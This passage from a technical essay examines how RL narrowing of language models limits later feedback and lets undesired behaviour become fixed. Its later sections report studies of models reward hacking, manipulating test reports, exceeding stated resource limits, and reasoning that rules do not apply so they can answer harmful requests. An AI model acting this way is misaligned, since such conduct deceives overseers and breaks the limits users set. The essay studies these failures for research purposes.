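Narrowing limits feedback on alternative solutions to a particular problem much more than feedback on general habits, unless the habits are extremely rare. A solution can appear only when its problem comes up. Over ten passes through the training data, with eight rollouts per prompt each time, a solution with a probability of 0.001 has a 7.7 per cent chance of appearing at least once. A general habit, such as asking for clarification, can appear on any prompt. With the same probability and number of rollouts per prompt, it would appear about eight times in a single batch of 1,000 prompts.

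Larger advantages do not make up for the missing samples. In a group of eight, a lone success has an advantage of 2.65 whether its probability was 0.1 or 0.001, but at 0.001 only about one-seventieth as many groups contain a success. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove for an idealised policy that as a solution becomes rare, its chance of appearing and its expected contribution to the gradient both approach zero.

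Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated how often a type of solution recovers once the policy rarely samples it. The policy had 300 possible answers, including two sets of correct ones, each representing a solution mode. A mode counted as under-sampled once a group of rollouts would contain fewer than one example of it on average. They varied the group size from 8 to 32, the strength of the KL penalty, and the initial balance between the modes. In 832 of 900 runs, a mode became under-sampled within 1,000 updates. Only 2.6 per cent of those modes recovered in the next 200 updates.

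An under-sampled mode can still receive feedback. With eight rollouts and a probability of one in eight, it appears in two-thirds of groups, so its further decline comes mainly from competition with the more common mode. However, the simulation gave every answer its own logit, so feedback on one answer could not carry over to another. A real network can generalise across answers, which might make recovery more likely.

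### Groups without contrast

A policy also gets no feedback from a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G rollouts in a group succeed or all fail is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight rollouts, that is 0.8 per cent when p is 0.5, 43 per cent when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 92 per cent when p is 0.01 or 0.99.

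Collapse can make uniform groups more common without changing average accuracy. A policy that solves every problem half the time almost always gets a learning signal. Model A in the earlier pass@k example has the same accuracy but gets no signal.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) reports uniform rewards in 58.8 per cent of 16,882 training steps in an ordinary GRPO run on the MATH dataset, with eight rollouts per prompt. The policy generated over 46 million tokens in those steps. The share of steps with uniform rewards rose from 53.6 per cent early in training to 61.8 per cent late. A policy that has mastered easy problems also gets uniform rewards on them, so the rise alone does not show that the policy had narrowed.

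The Python task in ModeBench is a clearer case. Before training, a 0.5-billion-parameter model almost always wrote eight different texts in eight attempts at a prompt. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that in all five runs with Dr. GRPO, the model later wrote exactly the same text eight times for every prompt. Identical programs get identical test results, so the eight answers to a prompt had to either all pass or all fail.

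*What Broke & Why* describes a more severe failure, in which a 14-billion-parameter model had to fix bugs in whole code repositories. In almost every group of attempts, all the attempts failed. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens. The handbook attributes the collapse to the combination of rare successes, all-or-nothing rewards and symmetric clipping. But groups whose attempts all receive the same reward produce no reward gradient, so the collapse must have come from the few groups with mixed results or from some other part of the update. The lack of reward signal better explains why the run did not recover.

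### Why filtering does not fill the gap

*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling to deal with uniform groups. The algorithm generates rollouts for more prompts than it needs, discards the prompts whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full, so every remaining group contributes to the update. In DAPO's experiments, training with dynamic sampling reached the same performance in less time.

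Filtering removes groups whose rollouts all received the same reward, but it does not find the successes that sampling missed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that a uniform group shows only that this sample contained no contrast, not that the prompt is unimportant. If the policy solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a filter on groups of eight rollouts discards it on 92 per cent of visits, and problems the policy never solves never enter the update.

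*ThinkPrior* (2026) notes that the filter also wastes computation by discarding rollouts after they are generated. Some methods avoid this by using past rewards to predict which prompts to skip. *Prompt replay* (2026) tested a related idea, returning more often to prompts that had recently given a strong signal. Uniform groups became much rarer and accuracy rose faster, but the run eventually levelled off and converged with the baseline. This would be expected if better selection saves computation without adding information the policy could not otherwise get.

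*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) instead gives harder prompts more rollouts, which can produce a signal that a fixed group would miss. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of rollouts needed to obtain at least one success and one failure on the same prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

If a model solves a prompt with probability p, it needs an average of 3 rollouts to produce at least one success and one failure when p is 0.5, about 10 when p is 0.1, 100 when p is 0.01 and 1,000 when p is 0.001. More sampling therefore works, but the number of rollouts needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to p.

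*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also objects that on hard prompts, filtering amplifies the average penalty for wrong answers much more than the average reward for right ones. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the average penalty rises as a result of removing the many groups in which wrong answers received zero. Rewards and penalties still balance within each remaining group.

A group with both successes and failures can still lack feedback on approaches the model didn't sample. If all eight rollouts use algebra and five succeed, the group helps the policy do algebra better but provides no information about geometry. A filter that removes groups with identical rewards would keep this one because its rewards differ.

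### Training on a second task

Petrenko and colleagues tested directly whether a narrowed model learns less from later feedback. They trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, then continued training the best checkpoint on AppWorld, and they repeated this in the reverse order. They compared three runs each of GRPO, DAPO and REPO-R, which adjusts advantages to hold entropy near its initial level.

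The mathematics training set had 563 problems, and AppWorld had 90 training tasks. These are the results of the first stage, starting from the original model:

| Algorithm | AIME 2024 score | Entropy change | AppWorld score (normal tasks) | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45% | −47% | 46% | −64% |
| DAPO | 43% | +158% | 51% | +40% |
| REPO-R | 45% | +91% | 49% | −9% |

In both task orders, the GRPO model did worst on the second task. The DAPO and REPO-R models began the second stage with plenty of entropy and kept exploring. Petrenko and colleagues conclude that the GRPO model had lost its ability to explore. They show the second stage as average curves without a table of final scores, so it is clearer that the GRPO model did worse than by how much.

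Training on mathematics first and AppWorld second affects how much the experiment can prove. All three models were about equally good at mathematics after the first stage, so the GRPO model was not obviously weaker before it started on AppWorld. But GRPO was also the weakest of the three on AppWorld when it started from the original model. If each run kept its algorithm for the second stage, as the description implies, GRPO might have done badly there from any starting point.

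The reverse order is better evidence. Starting from the original model, GRPO did as well on AIME as the other two algorithms, but after training on AppWorld it did worse, so something about the AppWorld training seems to have held it back.

### Was low entropy the cause?

Entropy is a plausible cause because a collapse on one task can carry over to others. *Omni-Thinker* (2025) measured how training on each of several tasks changed entropy on all of them. Training on mathematics or coding lowered entropy on every task, while training on creative writing raised it. The change depended more on the type of task the model was trained on than on the type it was tested on.

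The first stage could also have damaged the model in other ways. Neural networks sometimes lose plasticity, meaning that long training makes their weights harder to adapt to new tasks. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) found that supervised training on a sequence of tasks reshaped the model's output layer to favour the current task at the expense of the others, and that later tasks became slightly harder to learn. By contrast, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that large robot-control models remained highly adaptable through a sequence of RL tasks and forgot little. Sequential RL therefore doesn't always damage a model, but this result doesn't show what happens after entropy has collapsed.

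*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) provides a second test, in which supervised finetuning caused the narrowing. Aphale and Liu finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a pretrained model, on the same 5,000 programming problems for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes. They then gave each version 400 steps of the same GRPO training, with clip-higher and no KL penalty. All the versions began RL with similar coverage (pass@64 between 89.7 and 93.2 per cent). The table shows averages over three runs.

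| Supervised passes | Entropy before RL (nats) | pass@10 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL | pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 66.3% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 66.0% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 65.5% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 67.5% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 70.0% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The version with the lowest entropy looked best before RL and did worst afterwards. The gap between the first and last rows is 32.5 points in the quick tests during training, which used 20 samples per problem, but only 4.4 points in the final test, which used 128, so the larger figure warrants caution.

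Entropy does not fully explain the ranking either. The version with 3.8 passes had more entropy than those with 1.9 and 2.9 but did worse than both. Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the first token of the answer, so they may have missed narrowing later in the answer. Longer finetuning could also have caused harm unrelated to entropy.

When Aphale and Liu repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the problem disappeared. Entropy before RL fell from 0.399 to 0.185 nats, but every version improved slightly under GRPO. They attribute this to the models solving enough problems to keep getting mixed groups. With eight rollouts, more than half of groups are uniform once the success rate drops below 8.3 per cent, because 0.917⁸ is 0.5. The DeepSeek models started at 35 to 41 per cent. In one run, the most heavily finetuned Qwen model fell from 8.5 per cent at step 50 to 2.0 per cent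 at step 200, where about 85 per cent of groups would be uniform.

This fits the sampling account, in which low entropy is harmful when it leaves the policy without contrasting rollouts. But that account doesn't explain why the decline began, because the Qwen model started RL with a success rate of 18.7 per cent, well above the threshold. Aphale and Liu also tried a KL penalty and label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions during supervised training, but neither worked.

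Neither experiment isolates entropy. A cleaner test would train both the collapsed and the preserved checkpoints from the first stage with the same algorithm in the second. It would also need a way to restore the collapsed model's variety without changing anything else, which nobody has found.

### A theoretical limit

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that a poor starting model can make learning expensive for any algorithm that has to find good answers by sampling. They use "coverage" for something other than the set of problems a model can solve. Their coverage coefficient compares the starting model with the optimal policy under a KL penalty:

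$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

C is the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any answer relative to the starting model, so a large C means the starting model has poor coverage. If the starting model gives an answer once in a million samples and the optimal policy gives it half the time, C is at least 500,000. C roughly measures how many samples it takes to get a high-reward answer from the starting model.

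Suppose that rewards differ by at most 1, the KL penalty has strength β, and the policy has d adjustable parameters. In the worst case, an algorithm must either request scores for at least an eighth as many answers as exist, or draw a number of samples proportional to at least

$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C\right\}$$

The proof hides one high-reward answer among many. The algorithm can search through parameter settings until one makes the hidden answer likely, but the computation this requires grows exponentially with d. Otherwise, it must sample from the starting model until the answer appears, which takes about C samples.

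The middle term limits how large the bound can get. With β at 0.05 and enough parameters, the term is about 22,000, so the bound stops rising once C exceeds that number. A stronger penalty lowers this limit because the optimal policy can no longer depend on extremely rare answers.

The theorem assumes a simple policy, similar to a language model in which only the last layer can change. The algorithm learns about an answer's features only by sampling that answer, but it may sample from any policy of this kind, not just the starting model. The difficult case is a single prompt designed to be hard. The result therefore shows that no algorithm of this type can always avoid taking this long, but it does not predict how long a particular language model will take.

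This limit also applies more to computation than to feedback. Foster and colleagues cite an existing exploration method that needs a moderate number of scored answers even when C is enormous, although nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Their own algorithm also needs few scores, but the computation it requires grows with C. A developer with a poor starting model might therefore need no more human ratings than with a better one, but far more computation to find answers worth rating.

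Under additional assumptions, exploring one step at a time can reduce the number of samples needed to find a rare solution, because the model produces each unusual step far more often than the whole solution.

The theorem takes the starting model as given, so applying it to a model that RL has narrowed is an inference. If the first stage makes an answer 1,000 times rarer and the second stage uses the narrowed model as its reference, C can be up to 1,000 times larger for any target policy that relies on that answer.

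### When people provide the feedback

Human feedback has a similar weakness. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, on the assumption that the probability of a person preferring answer a to answer b is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

where r is the reward the model tries to estimate. Only the difference matters. If both answers are confident in tone, the choice between them provides almost no information about whether the rater would have preferred a more cautious one. If the answers are identical, the choice provides no information at all. Developers also need preference data on answers from the model they are training, as Lambert explains, so the range of comparisons tends to shrink with the policy's range.

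*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that similar answers hide people's preferences. In the study, 15,000 people in five countries chose among answers to everyday prompts, including answers written to reflect different values. Their choices varied widely within every country. Nearly all the answers in English from 21 language models expressed secular values and emphasised individual autonomy, which matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When a model produced four candidate answers independently, the set included one with traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average.

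To test whether models could learn the missing preferences, they then trained Llama models on three sets of candidate answers to the same prompts. The first set came from a single model, the second from 21 models sampled independently, and the third from a single model asked for four answers representing diverse values. Models finetuned on either of the first two sets beat the original model at expressing a chosen value only slightly more often than chance. Models finetuned on the third set won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

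In this second experiment, an AI judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment tests what a learning algorithm can learn from similar candidates, not how human raters behave. It also doesn't show that RL made the candidates similar. The claim that RL narrowing weakens later human feedback is a reasonable inference, but it hasn't been established. To test it, researchers would have to collect human ratings of one model's answers before and after RL and compare what a reward model learns from each set.

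Developers already discard some uninformative comparisons. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA removed from one preference dataset the pairs that raters had judged similar, reducing it from 40,000 pairs to 36,000. Removing these pairs, like removing uniform groups of rollouts, cleans the data but does not show what raters would have thought of a different answer.

More variety doesn't help, though, if the added answers are so bad that nobody would choose them. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that asking a model for diverse answers, or raising its temperature, lowered their quality as judged by a reward model. This is compatible with the result from Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to teach particular values that the usual candidates lacked, whereas *SIMPLEMIX* aimed at better answers in general.

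### Can feedback reach behaviour that the policy never samples?

The sampling argument is strictly true only if each behaviour has its own adjustable probability. In a network, behaviours share weights, so feedback on one answer can change the probability of others. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked prompts on which every rollout had failed early in a GRPO run. The policy later solved some of them, although it had received no direct signal from those failed groups. Progress was slow and depended on what the policy had learned from other prompts.

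This kind of generalisation requires the missing behaviour to share something with behaviour that does appear. It can also spread the narrowing, because the same shared weights allow mathematics training to reduce entropy on unrelated tasks.

Developers can make generalisation more likely by supplying the start of an answer. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PrefixRL, a method for problems the policy almost never solves. The training prompt includes the first part of a correct solution, and the policy writes the rest and learns only from the part it wrote. Success rates were near zero until the prefix included the key idea, and then rose sharply.

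Training on prompts with prefixes also improved the policy on the original, unprefixed problems, even when it was trained only on the prefixed versions. In the main experiment, which trained on both versions, PrefixRL reached the same reward as supervised finetuning followed by RL with half the computation, and its final accuracy on the training problems was more than three times as high.

PrefixRL needs one correct solution to each problem. Setlur and colleagues got most of these by sampling from the base model until it succeeded, and they counted that compute in the comparison. Solutions from another model family also worked. But the policy must still be able to complete a solution from its prefix, so the method might not work on Yang's locked problems, where a model often failed even after receiving thousands of tokens of a correct solution.

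*Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no correct solutions, only a second model that starts problems differently. A smaller, weaker model begins the reasoning and the stronger model continues it. The unfamiliar openings slowed entropy collapse and improved results on mathematics benchmarks, with larger gains at higher values of k. However, nothing ensures that the weaker model will start problems in the particular way the policy has lost.

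Demonstrations and distillation supply whole answers instead of openings. They need a person or a stronger model that already shows the desired behaviour, and someone has to know which behaviour is missing. The answers must also suit the model. Li, Galhotra and Cardie found that a small Qwen model assigned much lower probabilities to expert solutions than to its own correct ones, which can make expert solutions less effective for training. A small set of demonstrations can itself narrow the model. When Setlur and colleagues finetuned their model on correct solutions before RL, entropy quickly collapsed, and pass@64 dropped after about 100 RL steps.

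Using solutions from an earlier version of the same model avoids the mismatch. Li, Galhotra and Cardie sampled 128 answers per training problem from the model before RL and stored a varied selection of the correct ones. During RL, they replayed a stored solution only if the policy had become less likely to write it than the original model was. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, average pass@8 on six mathematics benchmarks was slightly higher than with GRPO (46.9 per cent compared with 45.4), and accuracy per answer was unchanged. Adding supervised training on the stored solutions without checking for this drop in likelihood cut accuracy from 24.8 to 21.7 per cent.

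This method requires access to the earlier model and enough computation to sample many answers from it, about 960,000 for the 7,500 problems in this case. Unlike the replay method tested on ModeBench, it cannot preserve solutions that the policy discovers during RL.

A developer can also return to an earlier checkpoint and train again. *Long-MDR* does this automatically when entropy keeps falling and reward has stopped rising. It restores the model and optimiser state from the last checkpoint before the collapse, then resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. This works only if the developer has saved that state and notices the collapse while a suitable checkpoint still exists, and it loses whatever the policy learned after that checkpoint.

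## Can RL fix undesired behaviours in place as well?

Yes, RL can fix undesired behaviours in place by the same process that removes good alternatives. If an exploit, meaning a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted, appears in the rollouts and earns more than average, RL tends to make it more likely. The policy then tries the intended solution less often, so later training has fewer chances to reward that solution.

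### An exploit that starts at 5 per cent

Suppose a policy solves a problem honestly 60 per cent of the time, uses an exploit 5 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. A flawed scorer gives 0.9 to the honest solution, 1 to the exploit and 0 to a failure. The table applies the plain policy gradient from the earlier three-answer example at four points.

| Honest / exploit / failure | Honest advantage | Exploit advantage | Honest logit change | Exploit logit change |
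|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 5% / 35% | +0.31 | +0.41 | +0.186η | +0.021η |
| 94.9% / 5% / 0.1% | −0.004 | +0.096 | −0.004η | +0.005η |
| 50% / 50% / 0% | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.025η | +0.025η |
| 5% / 95% / 0% | −0.095 | +0.005 | −0.005η | +0.005η |

In the first row, the exploit has the higher advantage but still becomes less likely relative to the honest solution, because the policy samples the honest solution twelve times as often. If the exploit stays at 5 per cent of samples, this reverses only when failures drop to about 1 per cent. With exact gradients the exploit would eventually overtake the honest solution, but in a real run it might become too rare to be sampled before that happens.

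GRPO speeds up the later stage. It gives a single exploit among seven honest solutions the same advantage as a single correct answer among seven failures, even though the exploit's reward is only 0.1 higher than that of the honest solutions.

If we swap the "honest" and "exploit" labels, the first row shows a common exploit displacing a rare honest solution that scores slightly better. Either behaviour can therefore persist because the model sampled it more often at the start.

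### Which exploits take hold

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how sampling and reward combine by training an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics. They used other language models as judges, which sometimes accept worthless answers such as a lone opening brace. For each type of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the first to do so had the highest product, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six.

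Exploits took hold only on hard problems, where the policy's initial accuracy was about 17 per cent, and never on easy ones, where it was 76 per cent. This fits the first row of the table, since an exploit gains little when honest success is common. The policy almost never produced these exploits naturally, so Lyu and colleagues planted them during supervised finetuning. Their results therefore show which of the available exploits comes to dominate, but don't measure how often exploits arise.

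In four further runs, the judge gave a higher reward to the exploit that the policy initially produced less often. This exploit later overtook its rival in three of the runs. In the fourth, it had disappeared from the outputs, and the rival remained. That is only one run, but it shows how a better-rewarded behaviour can lose because the policy no longer samples it.

An exploit can also displace honest answers quickly. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 320 rollouts of GRPO raised the share of answers the verifier accepted from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. If developers then repaired the verifier, about one in six groups of eight answers would contain a correct one, compared with nearly all groups before training (assuming equal success rates across problems).

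### Does more exploration help?

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) provide more direct evidence on exploration. They used GRPO to train instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid games. Each game has a visible reward used for training and a hidden score that measures what its designers wanted. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over one tile. The 7B and 14B models settled on this exploit, with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Neither model ever sampled a policy that completed laps.

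The exploit had little advantage over completing laps in visible reward. A much larger Qwen model that completed laps without training on the game averaged 24 on the visible reward and 48 on the hidden score. The smaller models seem to have settled on the exploit because they found it first.

With an entropy bonus coefficient of 0.01, the models still settled on the same exploits, and with 0.1 their outputs became incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that varying individual tokens does not make an agent commit to a different route. Two fixed coefficients are a limited test because such bonuses are hard to tune, but the result is direct evidence that raising token entropy may not remove an exploit.

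In another game, a forbidden shortcut carries no penalty when the supervisor is absent. A prompt encouraging exploration delayed the model's use of the shortcut but did not prevent it. The shortcut earns more reward here, so sampling the safe route would not be enough for RL to favour that route.

Exploration can also uncover new faults. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when rewards are exploitable, exploration may lead to better hacks rather than better solutions. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) saw this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, when they tried to produce reward hacking on purpose. Some of their models knew about the hacks only from synthetic documents, and the researchers had to raise the upper clipping limit and use larger groups of rollouts to get these models to hack. Even then, only the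 Olmo models learned to hack, while two GPT-OSS models did not.

### Learning to cross stated limits

Even a reward that accurately measures useful work can encourage an agent to exceed stated limits. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks where the instructions state a limit but the tools let the agent exceed it. In one, the agent completes computing jobs and may send only a limited number of requests to an external service. A program checks that the agent can reach the goal within the limit, and that some violation earns more reward than any permitted strategy.

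Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO in two ways. One version used only the task reward. The other subtracted 1 from the reward if the agent had broken a limit at any point, even if it later corrected the problem. These are the results for the request-limit task, with 48 attempts per figure:

| Measure | Before RL | Task reward | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
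| Attempts that broke it and beat every permitted strategy | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work completed under a tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work completed under a generous limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

When the limit was generous, the agent used the extra allowance in 94 per cent of attempts, so the penalty did not simply make it more cautious.

Task reward also produced violations where testing had found none. On nine of the request-limit tasks, the starting model broke no limits in 36 attempts, but the trained model broke a limit in 32 of 36. Zero violations in 36 attempts is still compatible with an average violation rate of up to 8 per cent.

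In a software-repair task, the reward depended on test reports that the agent could manipulate. Violations rose from 1 of 48 attempts to all 48. Even with full authorisation, the repair score fell from 0.93 to 0.21.

In one run, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, yet after 128 updates, 47 of 48 attempts at the request-limit task contained a profitable violation.

The penalty was much less effective at removing the behaviour than at preventing it. Shen took a model already trained on task reward and continued training it with or without the penalty. On the request-limit task, the model broke the limit in 34 of 48 attempts with the penalty and 44 of 48 without it. When the penalty was used from the start of training, the model broke the limit in only 4 of 48 attempts. The gap is large, although the two experiments used different test sets, so the figures aren't exactly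 comparable.

### Missing samples or a different context?

A lack of compliant samples can explain only part of this gap. Even the model that continued without the penalty obeyed the limit in 4 of 48 attempts. If compliance were spread evenly across tasks, about half of all groups of eight rollouts would contain a compliant one for RL to reinforce.

The other groups could make the behaviour worse. When all eight rollouts break a limit, the penalty lowers every reward by the same amount and so has no effect on the advantages. Training still reinforces whichever rollout completed the most work, even though it broke the limit. This follows from the reward rule, but nobody has tested how much it slowed the repair.

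Sometimes the correction is trained in a different context from the undesired behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, to follow a written constitution that forbids gaming evaluations. They then used RL on coding tasks that rewarded hacking. In one version, about a quarter of each training step consisted of single-turn questions on which the model was rewarded for following the constitution. This did not reduce hacking in code. On single-turn text tasks, however, models trained on the constitution still hacked about half as often as the original model given the same coding RL.

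The coding tasks continued to reward hacking while the models practised good behaviour in conversation, which is enough to explain this result without missing samples. The experiment therefore does not show whether chat-style training would remove hacking once the coding reward was fixed.

A second experiment shows that RL can change a model's behaviour in one context and barely affect it in another. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised it for answering the originals. In 60 steps, the share of seriously harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 per cent on new requests in mathematical form, but barely changed on ordinary requests. Models trained on the constitution reached about the same rate by step 120. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, these models first reasoned that the rules did not apply, so they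 had not simply forgotten the rules.

What a model learns on one kind of task can still carry over to another. In Shen's experiments, the penalty on resource limits also helped in a publishing workflow where the approval requirements changed partway through. The agent completed 89 per cent of attempts without a violation, compared with 53 per cent after training on task reward alone and 67 per cent before RL. In a harder version where permissions also changed, the penalty raised the figure only from 45 to 56 per cent.

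Hacking can also affect behaviour outside the tasks that reward it. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to hack coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. In a replication by Golechha and colleagues, hacking was common, but the wider misbehaviour varied between models and tests.

None of these experiments on context isolates the effect of entropy. The evidence suggests that developers should correct a fault in the setting where it occurs, and check that the model still produces good alternatives there. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) also raises the possibility that a model could influence what it explores in training.

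### When an avoided action returns

A lack of samples can also undo a correction. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games while a person, and later an automated system, blocked actions labelled catastrophic. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and the agent received a penalty for each attempt. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

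| How the agent chose actions | Catastrophic attempts per episode, still learning | Weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always took the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

Saunders and colleagues attribute the relapses to catastrophic forgetting. When the agent avoids an action, it no longer receives the penalty, and updates from other situations can gradually erode what it learned. It then tries the action again and has to relearn to avoid it.

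This is only an analogy for language models. The Pong agent was a small network trained from scratch, without the broad knowledge that pretraining provides. Golechha and colleagues did see some language models learn to hack, lose the behaviour and later relearn it, but they could not explain why.

### The benefits of narrowing

RL also removes bad behaviour by narrowing what the model does. Shen's penalty worked by making violations rarer, and a model should refuse dangerous requests almost every time. Preserving every behaviour the starting model had would preserve its faults too. A general entropy bonus carries this risk because it applies to rare harmful methods as well as rare good ones.

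A predictable model should also be easier to test. If it always responds to a prompt the same way, one sample shows how it handles that prompt. If it misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault. The Pong agent was completely reliable only when it always took its most likely action and its weights were frozen. With learning switched on, the same way of choosing actions produced the most catastrophic attempts.

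Predictable behaviour on tested prompts is weak evidence of how a model will behave on untested ones, and further training can invalidate the test results. Rare faults are also harder to study. Saunders and colleagues needed about 120 examples of catastrophic actions to train their automated blocker for Pong. A person could collect these in about four hours from an agent that was still learning, because it attempted such actions often. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting the same number would take 110 days once the agent had learned to avoid them.
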